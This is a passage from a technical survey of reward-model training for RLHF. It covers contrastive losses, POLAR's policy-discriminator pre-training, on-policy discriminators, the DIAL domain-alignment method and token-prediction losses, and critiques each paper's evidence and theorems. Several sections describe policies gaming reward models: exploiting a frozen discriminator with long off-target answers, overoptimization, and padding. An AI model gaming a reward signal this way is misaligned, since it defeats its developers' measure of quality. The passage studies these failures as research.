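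$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

One version of this term uses SimCSE, a method for training sentence embeddings. The network processes each response twice, with a different random 5% of its activations switched off each time. The two feature vectors form the positive pair, and the other responses in the batch are the negatives. The InfoNCE loss trains the network to match the two vectors that come from the same response, despite the missing activations.

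The other version uses SwAV, which compares clusters instead of individual responses. The network assigns each damaged copy to a mixture of $K$ learned cluster centres, and has to predict each copy's assignment from the other copy's features:

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_s^{(k)} \log p_t^{(k)} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_t^{(k)} \log p_s^{(k)}$$

Here $q_s$ and $q_t$ are the assignments of the two copies, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the predictions from their features. SwAV uses no explicit negatives and avoids collapse by spreading the assignments evenly across the clusters.

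SimCSE treats two answers to the same prompt as negatives, whereas RLP treats them as positives. This removes the pressure to erase quality differences, but the loss pushes two equally good answers apart just as hard as a good one and a bad one. It therefore rewards keeping any detail that identifies a response. The InfoMax loss, which had a similar aim, performed worst in RLP's ablation.

The overlap between preferred and rejected answers that motivated this work may not have been a fault. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, and a rejected answer to an easy question can be better than a preferred answer to a hard one. The reward head also needs only one direction in which the pairs differ, and a two-dimensional plot can easily hide that direction.

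Wang and colleagues also tried both losses on the difference $h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}$. This pushes the differences from separate prompts apart, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss trains them all to point roughly the same way, along the reward head's weights. The conflict may help explain why plain SimCSE gave the best results overall. Policies trained against the contrastive reward models, with no KL penalty, had steadier learned rewards than the baseline, and GPT-4 rated their answers slightly better. The steadier reward is weak evidence of quality, because the learned reward can also stay steady during overoptimization.

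All the contrastive pairs came from HH-RLHF, so none came from the policy being trained. SimCSE and plain SwAV need no labels, and a developer could apply them to policy samples. Wang and colleagues used policy samples only in a separate method, MetaRM.

### Recognising a promising solution early

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) used the labels to choose their pairs. They borrowed from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which situations tend to lead to a given goal. If a half-finished solution has features similar to those of a correct finished one, it is probably on track.

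A positive pair consists of two positions in the preferred response, an earlier one $i$ and a later one $j$. A negative pair consists of a position $m$ in the preferred response and a position $n$ in the rejected one. With $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the features at those positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h^+_i, h^+_j)\big) - \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\cos(h^+_m, h^-_n)\big)\Big)$$

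Nath and colleagues added the contrastive loss to the Bradley–Terry loss with a weight of 0.5. For mathematics, they trained on 257,584 pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong final answer. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, generated the solutions, so no training data came from the current policy.

Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks related to the training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. The test solutions came from the model later used to initialize the policy, so this tests accuracy on policy outputs better than most evaluations do. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%.

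Another experiment suggests that the network learned more than which tokens belong to the same response. That alone could have been enough to tell the pairs apart, since only the positive pair comes from a single response. Nath and colleagues averaged the features of all the preferred training solutions to represent success in general. They then took 50 solutions to each test problem and discarded any whose features had a negative cosine similarity with that average at any point. Majority voting among the rest scored 59.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.6% for all 50. An average over other problems would not have helped unless the features of correct solutions had something in common.

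The benefit was smaller in reinforcement learning. The policy started at 43.6% on MATH and, over four runs, averaged 45.1% with the contrastive reward model and 43.4% with an ordinary one. The average gain across all seven benchmarks was 1.7 points. Nath and colleagues suggest that the Mixtral data limited the gain, and propose retraining the reward model on labelled samples from the policy.

### POLAR: who wrote this?

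Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, dispense with preference labels for most of the training. Their starting point is a known property of the reinforcement learning objective. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes it, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. A response earns a high reward if the ideal policy is much more likely to write it than the starting policy is. In this sense a reward model compares two policies, and Dou and colleagues propose that it learn to compare policies in general before anyone specifies an ideal one. The equation motivates this proposal without proving that it will work, because it covers only the case in which one policy is already optimal for the reward.

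For each training example, they chose two policies at random. Policy A wrote two responses to the prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and policy B wrote one, $b$. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and scores the candidate relative to the reference. Pre-training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)\Big]$$

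This is the Bradley–Terry loss with authorship in place of preference. It trains the model to give a higher score to the candidate from the same policy as the reference, whether or not that candidate is the better response.

The corpus contained 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 models: 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one base model. The prompts were mostly the first 1 to 1,024 tokens of ordinary texts, which the models continued. Chat models wrote only about 1% of the tokens, so the pre-training covered far more of how base models continue documents than of how assistants answer questions. Some models fell into repetitive loops, which Dou and colleagues shortened but left recognisable because they treated looping as a trait of the policy.

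The reward models POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B were trained from existing language models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Pre-training POLAR-7B took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours.

### Adding preferences and a reference

Pre-training gives the model no reason to favour good responses, so a short second stage adds human judgments. Annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best one, $y_1$, became the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst:

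$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, y_2) - r(x, y_1, y_3)\big)\Big]$$

Dou and colleagues treat the three ranked responses to each prompt as if they came from policies at different distances from the ideal. Their main text describes all three as samples from one policy, but according to the appendix, most prompts came from public preference datasets with two responses each, and a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 supplied the third.

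They present the small number of labels as an advantage, comparing their 150,000 examples with about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, a conventional reward model. But their appendix gives Skywork-Reward-8B's training set as 80,000 pairs.

Unlike conventional reward models, POLAR also needs a good reference response for every prompt it scores. For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues had strong models write references for 1.25 million prompts. No human took part, but the reward then depends on access to a model worth imitating. A policy that finds a better answer than the reference may lose reward for differing from it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of needing references, and report early signs that a reference from another prompt with a similar line of reasoning can also work.

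### Where the accuracy gains came from

The main accuracy test used RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions with ranked responses. The top response served as the reference, and the reward model had to prefer the second to the third. POLAR-7B scored 81.0% on science and technology (STEM) questions, against 54.8% for the best conventional baseline, and 85.5% on creative writing, against 57.9% for the best baseline there. The comparisons and ablations in the appendices show that little of this advantage came from learning to tell policies apart.

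| Method | STEM | Creative writing | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-27B, no reference | 54.8 | 56.6 | 72.4 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B, with reference | 60.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 72.9 | 78.1 | 65.5 |
| POLAR-1.8B, pre-training only | 66.7 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| 7B model, fine-tuned with references, no pre-training | 77.4 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| POLAR-7B | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.3 |

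Much of the gain appears to come from seeing the reference. An off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding model, which only measured how similar each candidate was to the reference, closed more than two-thirds of the gap in both headline categories. (Its percentages do not fit the same question counts as the others, so Dou and colleagues may have tested it on a slightly different set.) Conventional reward models made poor use of a reference, probably because they were trained without one.

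Pre-training raised the STEM score by 3.6 points and lowered the creative writing score by 1.3. The published percentages are consistent with a STEM set of 84 questions, in which case 3.6 points would be three questions. Across all categories, the 7B model did no better with pre-training, and the smaller model gained only 1.4 points.

The categories in the headline results are also unusually favourable to POLAR. POLAR-1.8B scored 74.0% overall, less than two points above Skywork-Reward-27B, which was not given a reference. It scored slightly below Skywork on harmlessness.

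### Reinforcement learning tells a different story

Dou and colleagues trained four policies against each reward model with PPO and averaged each policy's scores over 20 benchmarks and several random seeds. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with POLAR-7B, but only to 49.6 with WorldPM, a conventional reward model ten times as large. Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR-7B and to 67.2 with WorldPM.

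The references gave POLAR information that WorldPM lacked. The references alone were not enough, since fine-tuning the InternLM3-8B policy directly on them left its average unchanged at about 56.4. But the fairest comparison is with reward models that had the same references and preference labels but no pre-training. This test also uses InternLM3-8B as the policy, which averaged 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

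| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 1.8B | Policy average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, no reference | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| No pre-training, with reference | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| POLAR | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At 7B, pre-training made no difference to preference accuracy but raised the policy's average by 2.4 points. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that standard preference tests don't measure something that matters in reinforcement learning. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the most accurate checkpoint of a single judge model was not the best one for training a policy.

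Better coverage could explain the result. RMB tests the reward model on finished responses from other models, while reinforcement learning applies it to whatever the policy is currently producing. Training on 184 policies might therefore help during reinforcement learning without changing the RMB score. Dou and colleagues do not report accuracy on samples from the trained policies, which would test this explanation.

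Extra training is another possible explanation. POLAR-7B processed 3.6 trillion more tokens than the model without pre-training, and might have become a better language model regardless of the pre-training task. A control that used the same amount of computation for next-token prediction would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

The gain was also uneven, with nearly two-thirds of the 2.4 points coming from three chat benchmarks that use language models as judges (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench). The policy had learned to resemble references written by strong chat models, so part of the improvement could come from a style that such judges score highly. Its average on mathematics, where style should matter less, still rose by 1.4 points.

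### What policy identity teaches

The pre-training loss has an ideal solution that shows what the model is learning. For a similar loss, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, prove that the best unrestricted score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely a response is among the positives than among the negatives. Applied to POLAR with a large pool of policies, this gives approximately

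$$r^*(x, y_{\text{ref}}, y) \approx \log \frac{p(y \mid x,\ \text{same author as } y_{\text{ref}})}{p(y \mid x,\ \text{random author})}$$

Any habit that varies between policies affects this score. Suppose half the policies in the pool use bullet points in 80% of answers and the other half in 20%. If the reference has bullet points, it probably came from a policy in the first half, and a second answer from the same policy has them 68% of the time. A candidate with bullet points then scores $\log(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$ higher than one without.

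Correctness also affects the score when some policies are more capable than others. Suppose half the pool answers correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30%. A correct candidate then scores about 0.69 higher than an incorrect one after a correct reference, but about 0.92 lower after an incorrect reference. Pre-training can therefore produce features that track quality, but whether the score favors correct or incorrect answers depends entirely on the reference. In this example, correctness also affects the score slightly less than bullet points do.

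Dou and colleagues regard this neutrality as an advantage. They argue that any criterion has an opposite, so pre-training should not commit to one. The model then learns from the fine-tuning labels which differences people care about, and the reference serves as an example of the desired behaviour. They acknowledge that pre-training alone is not enough. The pre-trained model scored 66.3% on RMB, hardly better than embedding similarity.

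One of their examples shows how far fine-tuning corrects the problem. The question is how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct answer in one sentence. POLAR-7B scored a short correct paraphrase at −1.3, a correct answer that counted the letters first at −6.5, and every answer with a mistake at −9.3 or lower. The model ranked the correct answers above the wrong ones, but showing the working lowered the score by about five points, probably because the reference didn't show any. Training on this reward would encourage a policy to copy the reference's style.

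The current policy may also be missing from the pool. Dou and colleagues expect the ability to compare policies to generalize to new ones, and they chose a varied pool for that reason. Their experiments barely test this, because the pool included the exact starting versions of three of the four policies they trained and 78 checkpoints of the base model behind the fourth. The reward model still had to score some unfamiliar outputs, since the policies changed during reinforcement learning. A policy built on a 2026 model would be a harder test, because the pool's newest models date from 2025.

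More pre-training would not necessarily improve preference accuracy. In models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, pre-training loss followed a smooth power law, falling by about 9% for a tenfold increase in size. But this loss measures how well a model can tell policies apart, which was a poor predictor of preference accuracy in the 7B ablation.

### Putting the current policy in the contrast

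Later methods train the reward model directly on the current policy's outputs. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat. A discriminator learns, with the Bradley–Terry loss, to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's. The student receives this score as its reward, and the discriminator keeps learning as the student changes.

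They also trained a discriminator for two epochs on the student's outputs, then froze it before starting reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting it, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The discriminator that kept learning remained stable for thousands of steps. This is similar to Ibarz and colleagues' Atari results, so training data that covers only the initial policy may not be enough.

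POLAR is also frozen during reinforcement learning, yet the policies trained against it improved over a full pass through 1.25 million prompts, or about 1,200 batches. Its much broader pool or the reference it receives with each response might explain the difference. Dou and colleagues publish no curves of learned reward against gold reward, so their results cannot show how close the policies came to exploiting POLAR.

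Continual updating has its own drawback. Ye and colleagues' discriminator treats every student answer as worse than the teacher's, even when it is better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) similarly contrasts expert demonstrations with current policy samples, and can also refit its discriminator during training. But a developer chooses the features in advance, so the policy samples change only how the discriminator uses them. *TAD* (2026), which applies the idea to robot control, describes its reward as a measure of "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success".

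Li and colleagues found that training a reward head to tell human captions from a policy's did not teach it to judge quality. They trained the head on a frozen vision-language model to prefer captions written by people to the policy's captions for the same images. It then ranked only 36% of pairs correctly on a general reward benchmark, worse than guessing. In every best-of-n test, it chose captions that described more things missing from the picture. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many differences between human and machine captions, such as length and style, which the head learned along with accuracy. Because the features were frozen, the experiment can't show whether full training would have done better.

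To fix this, they changed one fact in a human caption, such as the colour of a fence, and trained the head to prefer the original. This kept the author, length and style almost the same. Later they retrained the head on the policy's own captions, after automatic checks had labelled which ones contained errors. Captions selected by this head had a hallucination rate 5.1 points below that of the original policies, but the head's accuracy fell on every reward benchmark. The policy samples were useful here because the automatic checks labelled their quality, which could not be inferred from authorship.

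## Making policy outputs and labelled responses look alike: the DIAL method

POLAR and the discriminators that followed it learn to tell one writer from another, whereas distribution alignment trains a reward model's features until a second network can no longer use them to tell labelled responses from unlabelled ones. Wu and Choudhury (2025) apply distribution alignment to language reward models in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, and call their method Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL).

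The idea comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to train a model on labelled data from one domain (the source) for use on unlabelled data from another (the target). DIAL's source domain is a set of preference pairs, and its target domain can be answers in another language, longer essays or, during reinforcement learning, policy samples.

### One language model with two heads

DIAL attaches two heads to the features of Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. The reward head learns from the labelled pairs in the usual way. The other head, the critic, is a small network that also outputs one number. DIAL uses the critic's outputs to measure how far apart the features of labelled and unlabelled responses are.

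DIAL measures the difference between the labelled and unlabelled features with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that the features in one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other. For example, if the unlabelled features were an exact copy of the labelled ones shifted by three units, the distance would be three. KL divergence is less useful here because it can be undefined when the two sets do not overlap.

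Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is hard in a space of 2,048 dimensions, but an equivalent formula suits a neural network:

$$W_1(P_S, P_T) = \sup_{\|d\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_S}[d(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_T}[d(h)]$$

$P_S$ and $P_T$ are the distributions of labelled and unlabelled features. Among functions whose output changes by at most one unit for each unit moved in feature space, the formula uses the critic $d$ that gives labelled features the highest average output relative to unlabelled ones. Without that limit, multiplying the critic's output by ten would multiply the distance by ten.

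DIAL enforces the condition approximately, with a gradient penalty. The critic maximizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[d(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[d(h)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{h}}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat{h}}\, d(\hat{h})\| - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

The points $\hat{h}$ include both sets of features and random points on the straight lines between them. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) developed the penalty for image generators in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. They found that an earlier method, which limited the size of the critic's weights, pushed the critic towards very simple functions. They chose a target slope of exactly one because the best possible critic has that slope along the lines joining matched points.

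Training alternates between the critic and the rest of the model. The critic takes three steps with the language model frozen. Then the critic is frozen, and the language model and reward head minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

The language model therefore learns to shrink the distance that the critic has just learned to measure, while keeping preferred and rejected responses apart. Most of this design comes from *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017), which used it for classification. Wu and Choudhury replaced the classification loss with the Bradley–Terry loss.

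RLP's multi-view loss pulls together the representations of two answers to the same prompt, even if only one is right. DIAL avoids this problem because it compares the labelled and unlabelled responses as whole collections. Good and bad answers can stay far apart as long as the two collections have the same overall distribution.

### Four kinds of transfer

Before turning to reinforcement learning, Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on fixed datasets. They compared it with a reward model trained only on the source labels and with an oracle reward model trained on the target labels, which DIAL never received. The figures below are averages over the tests in each setting.

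| Setting | Source labels only | DIAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy, %) | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formal to informal English (accuracy, %) | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset (accuracy, %) | 84.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first two settings used answers to Reddit questions, which Wu and Choudhury translated or rewrote by machine. The third used a safety dataset, and the fourth used student writing with human scores. In most tests, DIAL also did better than a baseline that added next-token prediction on the target text.

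The essay setting looks most like a policy that has drifted far, since the labelled fragments had roughly 10 to 100 words and the essays 200 to 600. DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to the oracle on essays, but closed the whole gap in translation, where the target was the same kind of content in another language.

The first three settings also had an advantage that policy samples lack. Their target data came from preference datasets with the labels hidden, so half the responses were preferred and half rejected, just as in the source. The two sets could therefore be aligned without matching good responses to bad ones. The sentiment benchmark that Shen and colleagues used was balanced in the same way.

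### Adapting the reward model during reinforcement learning

RLP retrains the reward model once, then starts a new policy and relies on it drifting the same way as the old one. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Wu and Choudhury instead adapted the reward model repeatedly as a single policy changed.

The prompts came from *XSTest* (2023), which tests whether models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Each prompt should be either complied with or refused, so the true reward is easy to check. The language model Llama 3.1 8B classified each response as complying or refusing, and the response counted as correct if that was the right type for the prompt.

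Wu and Choudhury first trained an ordinary reward model for one epoch on a fixed set of preference pairs. They then trained an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B policy with PPO on 227 prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, the policy generated one response to every training prompt. Before the next epoch, they used DIAL to adapt the reward model, with these responses as the unlabelled data and the original pairs as the labelled data. They trained the baseline policy for the same number of PPO steps against the original reward model.

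Over three seeds, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster on the true reward and did better on held-out XSTest prompts. Wu and Choudhury report these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. They also halved the learning rates every five epochs in the DIAL runs to keep training stable, but the same schedule did not help the baseline.

This is the most direct evidence that aligning features on policy samples can improve a policy, but it does not isolate the effect of alignment. The adapted reward model also trained on the labelled pairs for 20 more rounds than the baseline's. A third run with the same extra training and $\lambda$ set to zero would separate the two effects. The true reward also covers only the choice between complying and refusing, so a policy could comply with a useless answer and still get the full reward.

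The sample is also small, with 227 responses in 2,048 dimensions. Even two sets of samples from the same policy would be some distance apart, so part of the language model's training might only remove differences due to chance. Wu and Choudhury report neither the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses nor its learned reward alongside the true one, so the experiment doesn't show whether DIAL made the reward model more accurate or harder to exploit.

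### What the theorem leaves out

Wu and Choudhury also offer a theorem to explain why alignment should work. They define a reward model's error as

$$\epsilon(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{lose}}) - r(x, y_{\text{win}})\big)\big]$$

where the true reward $f$ decides which response wins. If the score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between inputs, the theorem states that

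$$\epsilon_T(r) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(r) + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

The target error would then be at most the source error plus a multiple of the distance between the domains. DIAL has a loss for each of these two terms.

However, the distance in the theorem is not the one DIAL reduces. The theorem uses the distance between $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$, which are distributions over prompts and responses, while DIAL reduces the distance between features. Training can't change how far a set of English answers is from a set of Korean ones. One could restate the theorem for features, with $K$ as the size of the reward head's weights, but the theorem would then also have to assume that a given feature vector means the same quality in both domains. Training can break that assumption because it changes how the language model computes the features.

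The proof has a separate problem. It replaces the error with the function

$$g(x, y, y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

which no longer depends on the true reward. The proof then averages $g$ over two responses drawn in the same way from the same domain. Either response is equally likely to come first, and $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, so the average is exactly one half for every reward model, good or bad. The proof ends up bounding the difference between one half and one half.

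A small counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Responses are points on a line with reward $r(z) = 4z$, so $K = 4$. The labelled pair is at 0 and 1, with the response at 1 better. The unlabelled pair is at 0.01 and 1.01, with the response at 0.01 better. The distance between the domains is 0.01 and the source error is $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$, so the theorem bounds the target error at 0.038. The actual target error is $\sigma(4) \approx 0.982$. A true reward could plausibly reverse over such a short distance, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

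The corresponding theorem by Shen and colleagues has an extra term that rules this out:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + 2K\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T) + \epsilon^*$$

Here $h$ is a classifier and $\epsilon^*$ is the lowest total error on the two domains that any single classifier of the permitted kind can achieve. The term appears in earlier work, including *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which proves a similar bound with a different distance. That paper points out that if no classifier does well on both domains, we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good one for the target. Measuring $\epsilon^*$ requires target labels, which domain adaptation tries to do without.

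In RLHF, people's judgment of a response doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, so only the mix of responses changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimization as one of its effects. This isn't enough to drop the extra term. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift and with similar unlabelled data. In one of their examples, source and target points alternate along a line, arbitrarily close together, but all the source points have one label and all the target points have the other. They also show that reweighting the labelled data, which is how Ackermann and colleagues correct for drift, can help in one task and do serious harm in another that looks identical without target labels.

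### When aligned features give the wrong answer

Alignment causes a problem when the share of good responses differs between the labelled responses and the policy samples. Suppose 50 of 100 labelled responses are good, but only 10 of 100 policy samples are, because the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. If the reward model separates good labelled responses from bad ones perfectly and the features align perfectly, 50 policy samples must have features in the region that the good labelled responses occupy. Only 10 policy samples are good, so at least 40 bad ones must have features in that region.

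The same reasoning works when the reward model makes mistakes on the labelled data. Let $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ be the shares of good responses in the two collections. With perfectly aligned features, any classifier calls the same share $p$ good in both. Its error in each collection is at least the gap between $p$ and the true share, so

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \;\ge\; |p - \rho_S| + |p - \rho_T| \;\ge\; |\rho_S - \rho_T|$$

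*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves the case where the source error is zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a looser bound that also covers imperfect alignment.

Alignment causes the same problem when the policy improves as when it fails. Labelled pairs are half preferred and half rejected, so if reinforcement learning raises the share of good policy outputs to 90%, perfect alignment places at least 40 good outputs out of every 100 among the rejected responses. This mismatch could arise in the XSTest experiment, where the whole purpose of training was to raise the share of correct responses. The small weight on DIAL's alignment term may have limited the damage.

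A reward model has to rank responses, though, and a misplaced response does not always spoil a ranking. Alignment could give the 10 good samples the highest scores, put 40 bad ones in the rest of the upper half and the other 50 in the lower half. Every good sample would still score above every bad one, and the policy would receive a useful signal. But the alignment loss is just as low if the 40 bad samples score above the 10 good ones. Only the labelled pairs can influence which arrangement the network learns, and they may contain nothing like the policy's new mistakes.

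Even in the harmless arrangement, perfectly aligned features give labelled responses and policy samples the same average score, because the reward head is linear. If DIAL realigned the features perfectly after every epoch, a developer watching the average reward would not see that the share of good responses had fallen from half to a tenth.

Alignment can fail even when both domains have the same share of good points. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the source points lie between −1 and 0 and the target points between 1 and 2. The good points are those between −½ and 1½, so each domain is half good and a simple rule classifies everything correctly. Moving the source points up by one and the target points down by one aligns the two sets perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1, but the good source points are now in the upper half and the good target points in the lower half. Any classifier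 that is right about a source point is wrong about the target point in the same place, so perfect source accuracy means zero target accuracy. The alignment has raised the lowest total error $\epsilon^*$ from zero to one.

Zhao and colleagues also used an older alignment method to train image classifiers to transfer between three sets of digit photographs and scans. Accuracy on the target set rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source set kept improving. They attribute the fall to the digits appearing in different proportions in each set. If DIAL behaves the same way, a developer would want to stop training at the peak, but finding it requires labels from the target set.

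Two papers loosen this requirement. Wu and colleagues only require target features to lie where source features already are, with a limit on how much denser the target features can be than the source features in any region. In the example with 10% good samples, a limit of 1.8 times would be enough, because 90 bad samples could then share the region of 50 bad labelled responses. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reweights the source data before aligning. In the same example, each bad labelled response would count 1.8 times and each good one 0.2 times, so that both collections were 90% bad.

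Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights without target labels by comparing the classifier's predictions on the target data with its known error rates on the source data. This works if the error rates carry over to the target data, which is doubtful when a policy has found responses that the reward model misjudges. DIAL uses neither remedy.

### Spurious rewards and the fruit shortcut

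A reward model can get its training pairs right for the wrong reason, and Wu and Choudhury designed a toy task to test whether alignment helps. The reward model had to pick the odd one out from a list of four foods from one category and one from another. A model trained on lists of mostly fruit can succeed by learning "not a fruit", a rule that fails on lists of mostly snacks. The five categories gave 20 combinations of source and target, and DIAL did better than training on source labels alone in all of them, with an average accuracy of 55.9% against 31.8%. Guessing would score 20%. The ordinary reward model scored 9.1% when the source was fruit and the target was snacks, while DIAL scored 45.5%.

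Alignment may have helped because exactly one in five possible answers is correct in every category. If the data include all five answers to each list, 20% of the answers to the fruit lists are not fruit, compared with about 95% of the answers to the snack lists. The alignment loss penalizes a feature for "not a fruit" because its distribution differs so much between the two domains. A feature for "unlike the rest of the list", which is the right rule, is present in 20% of answers in both, so alignment favours it. The share of good responses from a policy is not fixed in this way.

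Wu and Choudhury describe a variation in which DIAL could fail, where the labelled lists contain four fruits and a vegetable and the unlabelled lists contain four vegetables and a fruit. They warn that the model could align the features of fruits and vegetables while still learning "not fruit". Suppose each list comes with one right and one wrong answer. Half the answers are then fruit in both domains, so a feature that records only whether the answer is a fruit is perfectly aligned. A reward model that prefers the vegetable gets every labelled list right and every unlabelled list wrong, and neither of DIAL's losses penalises the mistake.

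They suggest using more varied target data so that such shortcuts no longer fit. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines how varied the data is, and a similar shortcut is plausible. Suppose the longer answer in each labelled pair is better because it is more complete, but the policy has learned to pad, so its shorter answers are better. If half the answers in each collection are long, a feature for length is perfectly aligned between the two, and the reward model can keep favouring the padded answers.

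## Predicting the tokens of unlabelled responses

DIAL aligns two collections of responses, which causes problems when one has a larger share of good responses than the other. Token prediction avoids this by using each unlabelled response separately, hiding part of the text and training the network to fill it in. It also needs no critic. But the loss does not measure quality, so it helps a reward model only if features that help predict text also help rank it.

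### Two ways to hide a token

The usual design adds a token loss to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

Labelled pairs supply the first term and unlabelled responses the second. A language-model head sits beside the reward head and turns the features at each position into probabilities for a token. Masked prediction hides a random set $M$ of positions and recovers them from everything else:

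$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in M} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{\setminus M})\Big]$$

Next-token prediction uses only the text before each position, so $y_{<t}$ takes the place of $y_{\setminus M}$ and the sum covers every token.

A network trained to fill gaps in the middle of sentences needs features that encode the grammar, topic and tone of the words on both sides. For next-token prediction, the features must encode what the text so far implies about what follows, such as the style of the answer and how much of it is complete. Neither loss trains the network to detect a mistake unless the mistake changes the surrounding words. If a policy keeps giving the same wrong date for a battle, next-token prediction trains the network to expect the wrong date.

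Most current language models are decoders, in which the features at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Masked prediction suits decoders badly because they cannot use the words after a gap, while next-token prediction continues their original training. Wu and Choudhury therefore switched to next-token prediction when they adapted a masked-prediction method for Gemma.

Next-token prediction affects the reward score only indirectly. As *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) explains, the reward head computes the score from the features at the end token. No token follows it, so next-token prediction changes those features only through the weights that all positions share.

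### Product reviews

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, used masked prediction to carry a sentiment classifier from one kind of product review to another. They had Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 2,000 labelled reviews in each category and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. Their starting point was BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions. They first trained it to fill in hidden words in the target category's reviews. Then they trained the classifier on labelled reviews from the source category while masked prediction on the target reviews continued, using the loss

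$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data in a batch. With eight unlabelled reviews for each labelled one, masked prediction had eight times the weight of classification.

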